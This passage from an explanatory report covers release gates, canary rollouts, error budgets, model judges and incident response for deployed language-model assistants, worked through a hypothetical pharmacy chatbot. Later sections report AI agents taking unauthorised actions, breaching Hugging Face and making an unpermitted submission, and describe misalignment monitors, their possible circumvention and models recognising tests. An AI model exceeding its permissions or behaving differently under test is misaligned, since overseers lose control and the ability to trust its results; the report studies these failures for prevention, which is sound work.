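The chain might instead want to show that a version misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000. If the true miss rate were 0.1%, the chance of completing n tests without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. The chain therefore needs 2,995 tests without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, or about 4,740 tests with at most one failure. A version with half the allowed miss rate, 0.05%, would still have only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure.

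In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, each extra test added about six seconds to a run. At that rate, 2,995 tests would take about five hours. Writing that many realistic emergencies is harder than running them, because different wordings of the same message don't count as independent tests.

When a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero, and the smaller the test set, the higher it could be. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) used a majority vote of three model judges and found no failures on 394 groups of related problems, but reported that the true rate could still be as high as 0.76%. At that rate, the pharmacy would have 76 missed emergencies a month.

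Chance also affects whether a version meets an ordinary threshold. A version with a true pass rate of 93% meets a 95% threshold on 100 tests about 29% of the time, while a version with a true rate of 97% fails about 8% of the time. With 1,000 tests, the 93% version passes less than 1% of the time.

*AgentAssay* (2026) deals with this by adding an "inconclusive" verdict. A version passes only if its whole confidence interval lies at or above the threshold, and fails only if the whole interval lies below it. With a threshold of 85% and an observed pass rate of 90%, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200. With a threshold of 95% and 100 tests, only a perfect score would pass. The 93% version would almost never pass, but the 97% version would also pass only 5% of the time. Most verdicts would be inconclusive, and the team would have to run more tests or ask someone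 to decide.

Repeating the same test measures a different uncertainty, the variation between runs, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) likens to "flaky" tests in ordinary software. If the assistant mishandles a particular message one time in five, it will still pass five runs in a row 33% of the time. Repeats show only how reliably a version handles that message, so testing how it handles the variety that customers send requires new messages.

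### Canary releases

Test cases come from what a team can imagine or has already seen, so many operators also try a new version on live traffic. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) distinguishes canary releases from two other ways to do this, shadow deployments and A/B tests. In a shadow deployment, the new version answers real requests, but users see only the live version's answers. An A/B test measures business effects, such as how many customers complete an order.

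Customers never see the answers from a shadow deployment, so a bad answer can't harm them, but the test can't show how they would have reacted. A canary release can show this because it serves the new version to some customers. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a canary that takes, for instance, 10% of live traffic while the existing version serves the rest. If the new version's results hold up over a set period, it takes all the traffic, and if they get worse, the software rolls it back automatically. The canary may also reveal failures on unusual real documents in a version that did well on a curated test set.

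A canary release is a weak test for rare harms. At the pharmacy, 10% of traffic for a week includes about 233 emergencies. Version 42 would be expected to miss about one of them, with a 39% chance of missing none. It would take a month for the canary to include as many emergencies as the test set. Staff would also have to discover each miss, because a customer who receives bad advice may never report it. Canaries are much better at revealing common faults such as slow responses, broken formatting or a sudden rise in complaints.

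The comparison has to cover the same days for both versions. Customers ask different questions in flu season, so a candidate could look worse than last month's version only because its questions were harder. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on canary releases of models when the incoming data is changing. A candidate trained on recent data may have learned the problem it was meant to correct. The paper therefore treats the length of the comparison and the margin that triggers a rollback as things to test, whereas operators usually set them by custom.

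A rollback must also restore everything the earlier version depended on. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* treats the whole configuration, including any search index built for a particular model, as the unit of rollback. If the pharmacy restored an old model but kept a new index, it would be running an untested combination.

### Error budgets

A gate decision covers one version at a time, so incidents could accumulate even if every release passes. An error budget sets the number of failures allowed in a period, and new releases stop once that number is reached. The idea comes from the engineering of large online services. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that a service should not aim for perfect reliability, because beyond a certain point more reliability slows new features and raises costs while users barely notice the difference.

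Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* halts changes and releases, with exceptions, if a service has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks. The policy gives the team permission to work only on reliability for a while and is not meant as a punishment. Stopping releases makes sense because Google Cloud (2018) lists them among the top causes of outages at Google, although it describes a freeze as a last resort.

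The argument about users barely noticing does not apply to a missed stroke. The pharmacy still needs a budget above zero because no available version catches every emergency. Suppose the chain sets the budget at 15 missed emergencies a month. The chief pharmacist has accepted a risk of about 10 a month, and a version that averaged exactly 10 would exceed 15 by chance in about one month in twenty. A version that averaged 20 would exceed the budget in 84% of months, and version 42, at 40 a month, would almost always exceed it.

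In a hypothetical month, the chain has confirmed 4 misses when a new version goes live on the 10th. By the 18th there have been 9 more, for a total of 13. At the accepted rate, eight days would bring two or three misses, and nine or more would occur by chance only about once in 550 such periods. The incident lead rolls the version back without waiting for the budget to run out. The earlier version will probably miss about 4 more in the remaining 12 days, bringing the total to about 17. At the sixteenth miss, the chain stops all releases except repairs to emergency handling, so even an unrelated improvement to repeat prescriptions has to wait.

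If the budget reset on the first of each month, the product owner could release a risky version that day with all 15 misses available. A rolling four-week period like Google's prevents this because recent failures still count.

The budget also depends on how many failures the chain finds. If staff discover only one missed emergency in four, they count only 10 of version 42's 40 misses, and releases continue. This gives teams that want to keep releasing a reason not to look very hard for failures, so someone other than the product owner should count them.

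*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a single budget for all failures, weighted by severity: 3 for a critical failure, 2 for a high one, 1 for a medium one and 0.5 for a low one. The limit for customer-facing uses such as service chatbots is 5 weighted failures per 1,000 requests. Version 42's 40 missed emergencies, each counted as critical, would add up to 120 weighted failures in 2 million conversations, or 0.06 per 1,000. That would pass even a limit fifty times stricter, so rare but grave failures need a separate budget.

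A team can do more than freeze releases when a budget runs low. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a design for businesses that run AI agents, lets an agent do more on its own while much of the budget remains and sends more of its work to people as the budget shrinks. The pharmacy could send every question about a new symptom to a pharmacist once 10 of the 15 allowed misses have occurred. This would reduce the harm sooner than a freeze, which leaves the live version running as before.

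### Experiments on gates

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* covers 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases of its marketing assistant over four weeks. The main suite grew from 59 to 133 tests. The gate promoted 36 builds, held none and rejected 2. Both rejections came in the first two runs, when the assistant cited sources in 50% of the answers that needed them.

The threshold for citing sources was therefore the only one of the five that stopped a build. The score for keeping context was 100% in every run. When the study recalculated the decisions without the citation threshold, the gate promoted both rejected builds. The study presents this as evidence that the threshold detects severe regressions, but it had classed the builds as severe failures because they fell so far below that same threshold. No promoted build was rejected in a later run, which is mildly reassuring,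 but the assistant was still in a test environment with no outside customers.

Zeloni and colleagues tested their statistical comparison on simulated results. They generated 1,000 pairs of test runs for each condition, with 20 to 200 cases per run, and set the candidate's true pass rate five percentage points below, equal to, or five points above the live version's. For comparison, they also simulated a simple gate that promoted any candidate whose observed pass rate was no more than three points below the live version's. The results below are for runs of 200 cases.

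| True quality of the candidate | Simple gate promotes | AGO promotes | AGO sends to review | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points worse | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| No change | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| Five points better | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

With review starting at ρ = 0.4, which is stricter than the default of 0.5, AGO promoted fewer of the worse versions than the simple gate did at every test size. It still promoted between 30% and 35% of them in tests of 20 to 100 cases, and the improvement also came from sending more versions to people. At the default setting, Zeloni and colleagues report that AGO promoted between 29.8% and 43.9% of the worse versions, about the same as the simple gate. They did not try a simple gate with a tighter margin, which might have done as well.

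The simulation covers only the statistical comparison. Under AGO's rule for whole test runs, a single failed case sends a version to human review unless the metric is in observe mode. In the simulation, 95% of unchanged candidates would have had at least one failed case with only 20 tests, so the complete gate would have promoted very few versions without review.

For provider updates, Chishti and colleagues ran each of their 25 prompts three to five times on the seven Claude models, through the ordinary web interface. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data that a receiving program might not expect. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness could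 also explain the difference. The trial did not measure how often a gate based on such tests would lead to the right decision.

The deployer's own changes can do as much damage. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested five versions of a prompt on two small models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. Adding general rules to the prompt cut one model's score on answering from documents with citations from 26 to 9 out of 30, but raised its score on extracting data from 4 to 22. The total for this model, Qwen 2.5, fell only from 50 to 48 out of 90 across the three tasks. Compared with the original prompt, a fuller rewrite raised the total to 65 but lowered the citation score to 16, and a gate based on the average would have promoted it. Thirty cases per task were enough to reveal a drop this large, but would be far too few to detect the pharmacy's rare failures.

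The evidence is limited to one marketing assistant, a simulation, 25 manually run prompts and two small models. In each study, the people who designed the gate or the tests also ran the experiment. No study measured whether a gate reduced harm to users after release. Liang outlines a way to compare working methods: teams build the same application with the same time and models but in different ways, and the results are tested on a hidden test set. That would be a fairer trial, but it would still not count incidents in live use.

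### Models as judges

Many gates rely on a language model to grade answers, since people cannot read thousands of them before every release. Zeloni and colleagues tested how well two such judges recognised answers that the source documents did not support, using 1,200 answers from a public collection covering 12 sets of documents. Each judge's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen supported answer above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model, scored 0.603 and GPT-4o scored 0.783.

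The cheap judge returned correctly formatted scores with plausible explanations every time, so nothing in its output suggested a problem. GPT-4o's results also varied by subject, from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on questions written by experts. The labels treated as correct came from language models calibrated against people, so the test partly measured agreement between models.

Kadir's study of a filter to stop an AI tutor from giving away answers gives stronger reasons for caution about model judges. In one part, two runs of a model judge on the same 20 answers gave sharply conflicting results for mathematical quality. Nobody had kept the initial prompt, so Kadir did not rely on either run to claim that the answers were all correct. In another part, three Gemini models judged the same 480 student-tutor exchanges. One flagged the tutor for giving too much away in 275 of them, another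 in 41 and the third in 16.

Kadir also compared the majority verdict of a judge panel with that of three human raters on 236 replies. The panel cleared 98.9% of the replies the raters thought acceptable but caught only 5 of the 48 (10.4%) in which they saw a leak. The raters often disagreed, and Kadir treats this comparison as exploratory. But if a judge with the same error rates had graded version 42's 1,000 test emergencies, it would probably have missed all four real failures and raised about 11 false alarms.

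People and automated gates can also disagree because they check for different things. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, two people and a model judge assessed 60 cases without seeing the gate's verdicts. The people agreed with each other in 83% of cases but with the gate in only 67% and 63%, which for one of them was no better than chance. The gate had failed 20 cases, 16 for slow responses and 4 for sending the question to the wrong component, and neither fault is visible in the text of an answer. The model judge rejected 9 of the 40 cases that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features. The study concludes that the two kinds of check complement each other, but the result also means that the gate alone missed errors that could mislead users.

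Zeloni and colleagues would let a judge model block a release only after a trial against human labels from the same field. They ask for at least 100 cases, including borderline ones, each labelled independently by two people. Changing the judge model, its instructions or the threshold requires a new trial. Without a valid trial, the judge can only send cases to people. Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML*, propose similar precautions for work on financial crime. They would check whether a judge changes its verdict when the answers appear in a different order, and send cases to people when judges disagree. They measured the speed and cost of running the models but give no figures for the effect of the gate.

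### Optimising for the gate

A serious objection to gates is that teams will learn to pass them without making the system safer. They can do this without being dishonest. The team wrote the filter in version 43 of the pharmacy assistant after reading the conversations in which version 42 had failed, and the test lead then tested version 43 on the same 1,000 emergencies. She found only one failure, but the assistant may miss a larger share of the emergencies that customers write about next month, so the chief pharmacist's estimate of 10 misses a month may be too low.

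In Kadir's study, an early version of a checker for leaked answers caught 40% of the leaks in a set of 200 cases. After Kadir revised its rules to fit that set, it caught all of them and raised no false alarms. It then caught none of the leaks in 200 new cases, where the answers were encoded in unfamiliar ways.

Teams can also exploit the measure itself. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* acknowledges that an assistant could satisfy its test for evidence by adding citations that do not support the answer. Teams can also raise their chance of passing by repeating the test. A version with a true pass rate of 93% has a 29% chance of reaching a 95% threshold on 100 test cases, and a 64% chance of reaching it at least once in three attempts with fresh cases. A gate should therefore record every attempt, including failed ones.

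One reply is to keep adding tests. In the marketing study, the share of tasks completed fell slightly as the suite grew, and the study argues that a team writing tests to suit its system would have seen steady or rising scores. The drop is weak evidence, since a system tuned to the old tests could also do worse on new ones. Liang recommends hidden test sets that change over time, along with human review and samples from live use. The pharmacy could keep known failures as regression tests, which the team may study freely, and base the release decision on emergencies the team has never seen. The team learns something about the hidden set each time it sees a version's results, so the test lead has to replace some of the cases regularly.

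Samples from live use are the best check, because customers do not write their messages to suit the test. But they are hard to collect when only one conversation in 200 is an emergency. If the chain searched its logs using the filter's list of symptoms, it would miss the same messages the filter misses. The test lead would need to find them through other sources, such as complaints, pharmacists' reports and a random sample of ordinary conversations. If these turned up many more missed emergencies than the tests had predicted, the chain would know that its test set no longer resembled what customers ask.

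## Incident response plans

No release gate catches every fault. Teams discover some faults only through a complaint, an alert or a sampled conversation, when customers are already using the faulty version and nobody yet knows the cause. An incident response plan specifies in advance who acts, how quickly, and what they may switch off.

### From first report to retrospective

The usual steps in an incident response plan come from computer security. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the first full proposal for large AI models, adapted them from a 2012 NIST guide to handling security incidents. It divides the work into four stages. During preparation, a developer lists the harms it fears, sets triggers for action, names the people who decide, and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable. During monitoring and analysis, it detects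 problems and separates real incidents from false alarms. During execution, it judges the severity and contains the harm. During recovery and follow-up, it finds the root cause, returns the model to service and learns from the incident.

At the pharmacy chain, incident I-57 began when the woman whose father had slurred speech complained to a pharmacist. An automated monitor might have detected the problem sooner, but a monitor for rare harms raises mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags 8 of the 10 emergencies that the assistant misses in a month, and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other conversations. With 2 million conversations a month, about 2,000 alerts would be false, and about one alert in 250 would be real. O'Brien and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue" and want developers to keep adjusting their monitoring rules.

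Triage means deciding whether a report is real and how urgent it is. The pharmacist on call reads the log and confirms that the assistant left out the urgent-care advice. He can't yet tell how urgent the report is, because the chief pharmacist has accepted about 10 missed emergencies a month and this could be one of them. He sends the same message to the live version ten more times, and it omits the advice every time. Because the next customer with the same symptom will probably get the same answer, he assigns the report the highest severity level.

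Containment can start before anyone knows the cause. The pharmacist saves the logs and a copy of the live configuration, since a rollback can erase evidence, and then restores version 41. The next morning, investigation traces the problem to the shortened symptom list. Correction has to cover the deployment software as well as the list. Version 43 needs a new release decision, and recovery adds a period of closer monitoring.

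In the retrospective, the organisation examines why it did not prevent the incident or notice it earlier. At the pharmacy, the most useful finding is that engineers did not think of a filter change as a release. Restoring the old list would have repaired the assistant without revealing this. Each follow-up action needs a named person and a date.

### Severity levels

A severity level spares staff from having to negotiate the urgency of each incident while it is happening. The pharmacy chain might use four.

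| Level | Criterion | Start of response | Who must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fault could cause serious harm and customers are still exposed | At once, day or night; the incident lead may halt the version | Chief pharmacist and digital director within an hour |
| 2 | The fault could cause serious harm, but staff have contained it | Within four hours | Chief pharmacist the same day |
| 3 | The fault causes confusion, delay or minor harm | Next working day | Product owner |
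| 4 | The assistant broke a rule without exposing anyone to harm | Weekly review | Test lead |

The levels depend on the harm a fault could cause. The father in I-57 recovered only because his daughter ignored the assistant's answer, and another customer might not recover. If the chain graded incidents by outcome, it would treat near misses as minor and learn little from them.

The first grade is often a guess, so staff need to be able to change it as they learn more. Starting too high is safer, because too high a grade makes a few people lose some sleep, while too low a grade may leave customers at risk for days before it is raised. The incident record should keep each grade with its time and reasons, so that a product owner can't lower a grade to avoid a halt without leaving a trace.

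### The range of corrections

O'Brien and colleagues list five groups of "deployment corrections", which a provider can combine. Their discussion of drawbacks is mainly about shutdown. The other drawbacks in the table follow from the restrictions themselves.

| Correction | What the provider can do | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people or groups, or serve only an approved list | Innocent users may lose access, and so does everyone off the list |
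| Limit frequency | Cap prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Busy services slow down, and long tasks may stop halfway |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can consider, limit independent action or remove customers' ability to train it further | Filters block some harmless answers, and products that need the feature stop working |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications or cut off web browsing and other tools | Businesses in the banned field need another model |
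| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it or forbid its return before an independent review | Every product that depends on it fails unless it has a fallback |

Shutting down a model can itself cause harm, and O'Brien and colleagues note that in some industries it could lead to deaths. Shutdown also becomes harder as more businesses depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either.

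A fallback reduces the disruption, and O'Brien and colleagues want providers and customers to agree on one by contract. It might be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The pharmacy's staff could not handle 2 million conversations a month, so the chain might instead keep a fixed page that tells people with dangerous symptoms to seek urgent care and directs everyone else to a shop.

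Two invented scenarios show why the choice of correction depends on the threat. In one, people use a model to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores an hourly limit on prompts but exempts customers such as emergency services. In the other, attackers get past a model's filters and obtain instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The company considers limiting access to approved customers but withdraws the model completely, because the attackers could break into the approved accounts.

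All of this assumes that the provider controls access to the model. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

O'Brien and colleagues leave each company to decide who may order a correction, but offer some precedents. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop work. When a vaccine trial pauses because a participant falls ill, an independent safety board investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review its recommendation. Both precedents fit the earlier argument for letting many people halt a version and few restart it, although vaccine trials also involve people outside the company. For harms that happen too fast for human judgment, O'Brien and colleagues would let software act alone, for example by blocking an answer that explains how to design a pathogen.

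OpenAI has since built a monitor that can intervene in a single session. According to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it reviews everything a model has done during a long task, and can pause the session and alert the user. Because a mistaken pause interrupts only one person's work, the company can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a shutdown. But the user decides whether the alarm was false, and a user who wants the task finished has a reason to decide that it was.

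### OpenAI's plan and its public reports

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) summarises the company's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off OpenAI's platform. Staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, then notify the appropriate teams. Response teams contain the incident and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. They then make longer-term repairs and check whether the law requires a report.

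These steps closely match the 2023 proposal. But the summary omits severity levels, response times, a list of corrections and who may withdraw a model. An outsider can therefore tell that OpenAI has a procedure, but not what would trigger a halt. The plan also makes the retrospective optional, which is reasonable for a minor incident but hard to justify for a severe one.

Detection also includes searching for faults that nobody has reported. OpenAI uses models to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. This can reveal problems that no test covers. The search includes only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models, and it would miss a user who is happy with dangerous advice.

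A separate, voluntary process governs what OpenAI tells the public. The company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, having promised it after confirming its role in an incident on a German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the incident did not fit neatly into the reporting categories of the EU code of practice.

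OpenAI's reporting framework covers behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee may flag a case. Investigators then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. A published report covers what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

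OpenAI aims to publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve, according to Fried and Sabin's Axios report, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (2026). Larger investigations, which generally involve third parties, have no fixed deadline. OpenAI may publish a notice before an investigation ends, but security and legal duties can delay the details.

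The deadlines therefore do not apply to many of the cases in which outsiders have the most at stake. OpenAI said its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would have gone on the slow track (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). There are good reasons to take longer when another company's security is involved, but if OpenAI promised a date for the early notice, the public would at least know by then that something had happened.

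A publication target also doesn't speed up detection. OpenAI said its first six reports covered behaviour observed in the previous six months. Yet Fried and Sabin date two of the file uploads to October and January, so OpenAI published the earliest event about eleven months after it happened. OpenAI may not have noticed that event until later. The company concedes that its earlier disclosures were ad hoc and too infrequent.

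OpenAI's staff decide which cases to publish. Employees who disagree can appeal to senior leadership, but Fried and Sabin don't mention any way to appeal outside the company. OpenAI cautions that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. More reports could mean worse models, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also took months to disclose similar incidents. OpenAI says that no industry-wide standard exists for such disclosures and that it wants to develop one with other developers, researchers and regulators.

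### From the incident back to the release gate

An organisation that contains an incident and restores service can still release the same fault again. To prevent this, staff have to turn the incident into evidence and use it in the next release decision.

Staff first try to reproduce the fault. For this they need the complete conversation and the configuration that was live, including any documents the search step returned. If a fault affects only 5% of answers to a message, ten reruns will miss it 60% of the time, and staff need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An incident that staff cannot reproduce should stay open, with the failed attempts on record.

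Next, staff should run the regression test on the faulty version before testing any repair, as the pharmacy's test lead did. If the faulty version passes, the test cannot show that a repair worked. For an occasional fault, the test also needs enough runs and a maximum failure rate.

The same fault may affect the other phrases that the engineer removed from the symptom list along with "slurred speech", so each needs its own test. The chain must also check any other service that uses the list. About 2,300 customers described emergencies during the week that version 43.1 was live. Staff can search the logs for the removed phrases to find and contact customers who did not get the right advice.

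Finally, the risk owner reopens any risk acceptance that the incident contradicts. An incident contradicts an acceptance if a safeguard failed or changed, as with A-12, if the harm is more frequent or more serious than the risk owner assumed, or if the acceptance did not mention that kind of harm. OpenAI's governance framework is a starting point for this check, because the company records foreseeable conditions that may invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk.

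OpenAI took some of these steps in 2026, after a model for long, unsupervised tasks took unauthorised actions during internal use. The company paused access, wrote evaluations based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better and built the session monitor. It then replayed some of the earlier cases with the new safeguards and restored limited access. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

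OpenAI gives no counts, however, and notes that a replayed model may not repeat its earlier behaviour. A stronger test would replay each case many times with the old safeguards and many times with the new ones. Without that comparison, a replay without problems may only mean the model behaved better by chance. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first several weeks after access resumed. That is encouraging, but several weeks of limited use would reveal few rare failures.

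OpenAI described a more regular practice in *How we measure alignment* in December 2026. According to the post, staff often turn a known failure into a fixed set of tasks and run it on successive models to detect regressions. They also use "auditor agents", AI systems that vary tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour. When an auditor finds a failure that existing tests do not cover, staff validate the finding and write a fixed test for it. They can thus have a regression test for a fault before it harms anyone. The post does not report how often these tests have caught a returning fault.

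A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test obeyed warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in live use. The scores are therefore useful for comparing versions, but a poor estimate of how often users will encounter the fault.

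### Where plans run into trouble

Plans call for identifying a root cause, but an incident often has several causes. The pharmacy's assistant failed because an engineer shortened the list, the software accepted this unapproved change, and the model did not recognise an emergency without the filter. If the chain only restores the list, the assistant will still fail customers who describe a stroke in words not on it. Kai Chen, research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, likewise told Axios that the company's incidents resulted from both inadequate security controls and unexpectedly fast progress in the models' capabilities. Better controls may be the quickest repair, but they do not change the model's behaviour.

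It is also difficult to tell which repair worked. OpenAI changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls before it restored access to its long-running model. Changing all three was sensible when the aim was to reduce the risk quickly, but the episode will not show whether the company can safely relax one of them later.

Rolling back is risky because an earlier version may contain the same fault, or an older one that staff have forgotten. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing previous versions too when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. Before restoring version 41, the pharmacist on call could spend a few minutes checking for the new fault by sending it the woman's message twenty times. If that version mishandled the message one time in five, it would pass all twenty trials only about 1% of the time. To guard against older faults, the chain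 has to run every new regression test on its rollback version as well as on each candidate.

A rollback cannot undo every harm. OpenAI quickly closed a public submission that its long-running model had made without permission, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

Security experts have started to call for incident response plans designed for AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 people in industry, government and research. It ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities, though not among the ten most important. The proposal calls for playbooks that suit AI supply chains and the different ways organisations deploy models. This is evidence that experts see a gap, but the paper did not test existing playbooks. Several of its authors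 disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

The pharmacy will find it hard to investigate an incident because the evidence is split between it and its provider. The pharmacy has the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the customer's complaint. The provider knows what changed on its servers and may be able to inspect the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. A flag means only that someone needs to review what the agent did, and OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems or stop legitimate work. The pharmacy then has to find out whether its own instructions, the model or the monitor was at fault.

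The chain should therefore agree on some terms with its provider before an incident. It needs a contact who answers at night, an identifier for the exact model version behind each answer, a promise to preserve the relevant logs, and a commitment on how soon the provider will disclose a recent change. A provider may refuse some of these terms, especially to a small customer. In that case the chain should plan to contain incidents without the provider's help and keep its own record of everything it sends to and receives from the model.

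## Accepting the remaining risk

After incident I-57, the pharmacy chain cannot bring back version 43 of its assistant until the chief pharmacist decides again whether to accept its risk. All her options carry some risk, including switching the assistant off. But she can find out how large the risk is, ask what would reduce it, and set a date for a mandatory review.

### An official who authorises the system

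US federal agencies have long had a formal version of this decision. Before an agency runs an information system, an authorising official must sign an authorisation to operate. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, staff first give the official a plan describing the system and its safeguards, an assessor's report on how well the safeguards work, and a plan, with dates, for fixing the weaknesses. The official can refuse, and an approval comes with terms and conditions, an end date or a schedule of reviews, and sometimes a list of events that reopen the decision. A deputy may handle all the preparation, but only the official may decide and sign.

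The person who accepts the remaining risk should be someone who could have refused it. An engineer who can neither delay a release nor pay for a repair has no real choice, so their signature means little. A committee can refuse, but it makes it unclear who is responsible, so it is safer to have the committee advise and one person sign.

The chief pharmacist's new acceptance, A-13, can follow the same pattern. It has to state the risk precisely enough for a later reader to tell whether she was wrong. For example, "The assistant will fail to advise urgent care in about 10 emergencies a month" is a prediction that could turn out to be false. "The assistant may give incomplete advice" is too vague, because it would cover almost anything, including I-57.

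The evidence for A-12 was one failure in 1,000 test emergencies, which the team had studied while building the filter. This time the test lead uses 2,000 new emergencies, and version 43 fails in 2 of them. The best estimate is still 10 missed emergencies a month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 36. A-13 should give the upper figure too. If the chief pharmacist would accept 10 a month but not 36, she needs more tests before she signs.

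The acceptance also lists the safeguards she relies on, such as symptom list 6, and the conditions the chain must meet while the acceptance lasts. One condition might be that a pharmacist reads a random sample of conversations every week. The decision reopens at once if the filter or the model changes, if there are more than 15 confirmed misses in four weeks, or if a kind of harm appears that A-13 does not mention. The expiry date is for changes that none of these events would reveal, such as a gradual rise in risk as customers come to trust the assistant with more serious questions.

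Suppose the independent reviewer thinks that a list of symptoms is too fragile a safeguard, and the chief pharmacist signs anyway. A-13 should include the objection and the pharmacist's answer. After another incident, investigators could see whether she had been warned and why she rejected the warning. The next risk owner would also know which assumption to check first.

The chief pharmacist is accountable for accepting the remaining risk, but cannot consent to it on behalf of the customers who could be harmed, such as someone whose stroke the assistant fails to recognise. The chain can at least tell customers plainly that the assistant sometimes misses emergencies and, before deciding, ask patients' representatives how much risk they would tolerate.

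### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind such a decision. It breaks the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the UK nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. It has since spread to the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and references to data at the bottom. By 2014, about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

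The pharmacy's main claim could be that version 43, with symptom list 6, is safe enough to answer customers until 31 July. Four smaller claims might support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant recognises nearly all emergencies | 2 failures in 2,000 new test emergencies | Former patients wrote the test messages in their own words, so they should resemble real ones | Real customers may be vaguer or may write in another language |
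| A pharmacist catches most of the emergencies it misses | In a trial, pharmacists caught 8 of 10 planted messages | Software sends a pharmacist every conversation that mentions a new symptom | Ten messages are few, and the software may overlook a symptom |
| No unapproved change reaches customers | The deployment software rejected 20 out of 20 unapproved configurations | Every change by the chain has to pass through this software | The provider can change the model without using it |
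| Staff would notice a rise in misses and restore a safe version | A drill took 25 minutes from complaint to rollback | Complaints and weekly samples would reveal a large rise | A customer who receives bad advice may never complain |

The table needs the argument column to connect the test results to the claims. For example, two failures in 2,000 tests support the first claim only if the test messages resemble what customers write, and a reviewer can challenge that assumption without disputing the count.

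Setting out the claims together also reveals a weakness that is easy to miss when different teams test each safeguard. If the assistant misses 10 emergencies a month and pharmacists catch 8 in 10 of those, about 2 should remain. This assumes that pharmacists catch the assistant's misses as often as they caught the planted messages. But if a customer describes a stroke in unusual words, both the assistant and the software that alerts the pharmacist may miss it. The true figure could therefore be much closer to 10, so the test lead should test both safeguards together on the same messages.

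### How frontier AI safety cases compare with engineering practice

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. The proposal does not cover businesses that build products on these models, so the pharmacy would have to adapt the method.

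Feakins and colleagues compared this proposal and the work that followed it with long-standing practice in safety-critical engineering, where a failure can kill people or do serious damage. Their main complaint is that many AI safety cases begin with a finished model and argue that tests have found nothing dangerous in it. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the case. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin before training, to influence decisions about data and methods, and to stay in use until the developer retires the system.

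Feakins and colleagues also found missing arguments. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why that evidence would be enough. Another proposal treats organisational culture as relevant only to less capable systems. They suggest the reverse may be true, because the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety depends on the people running it.

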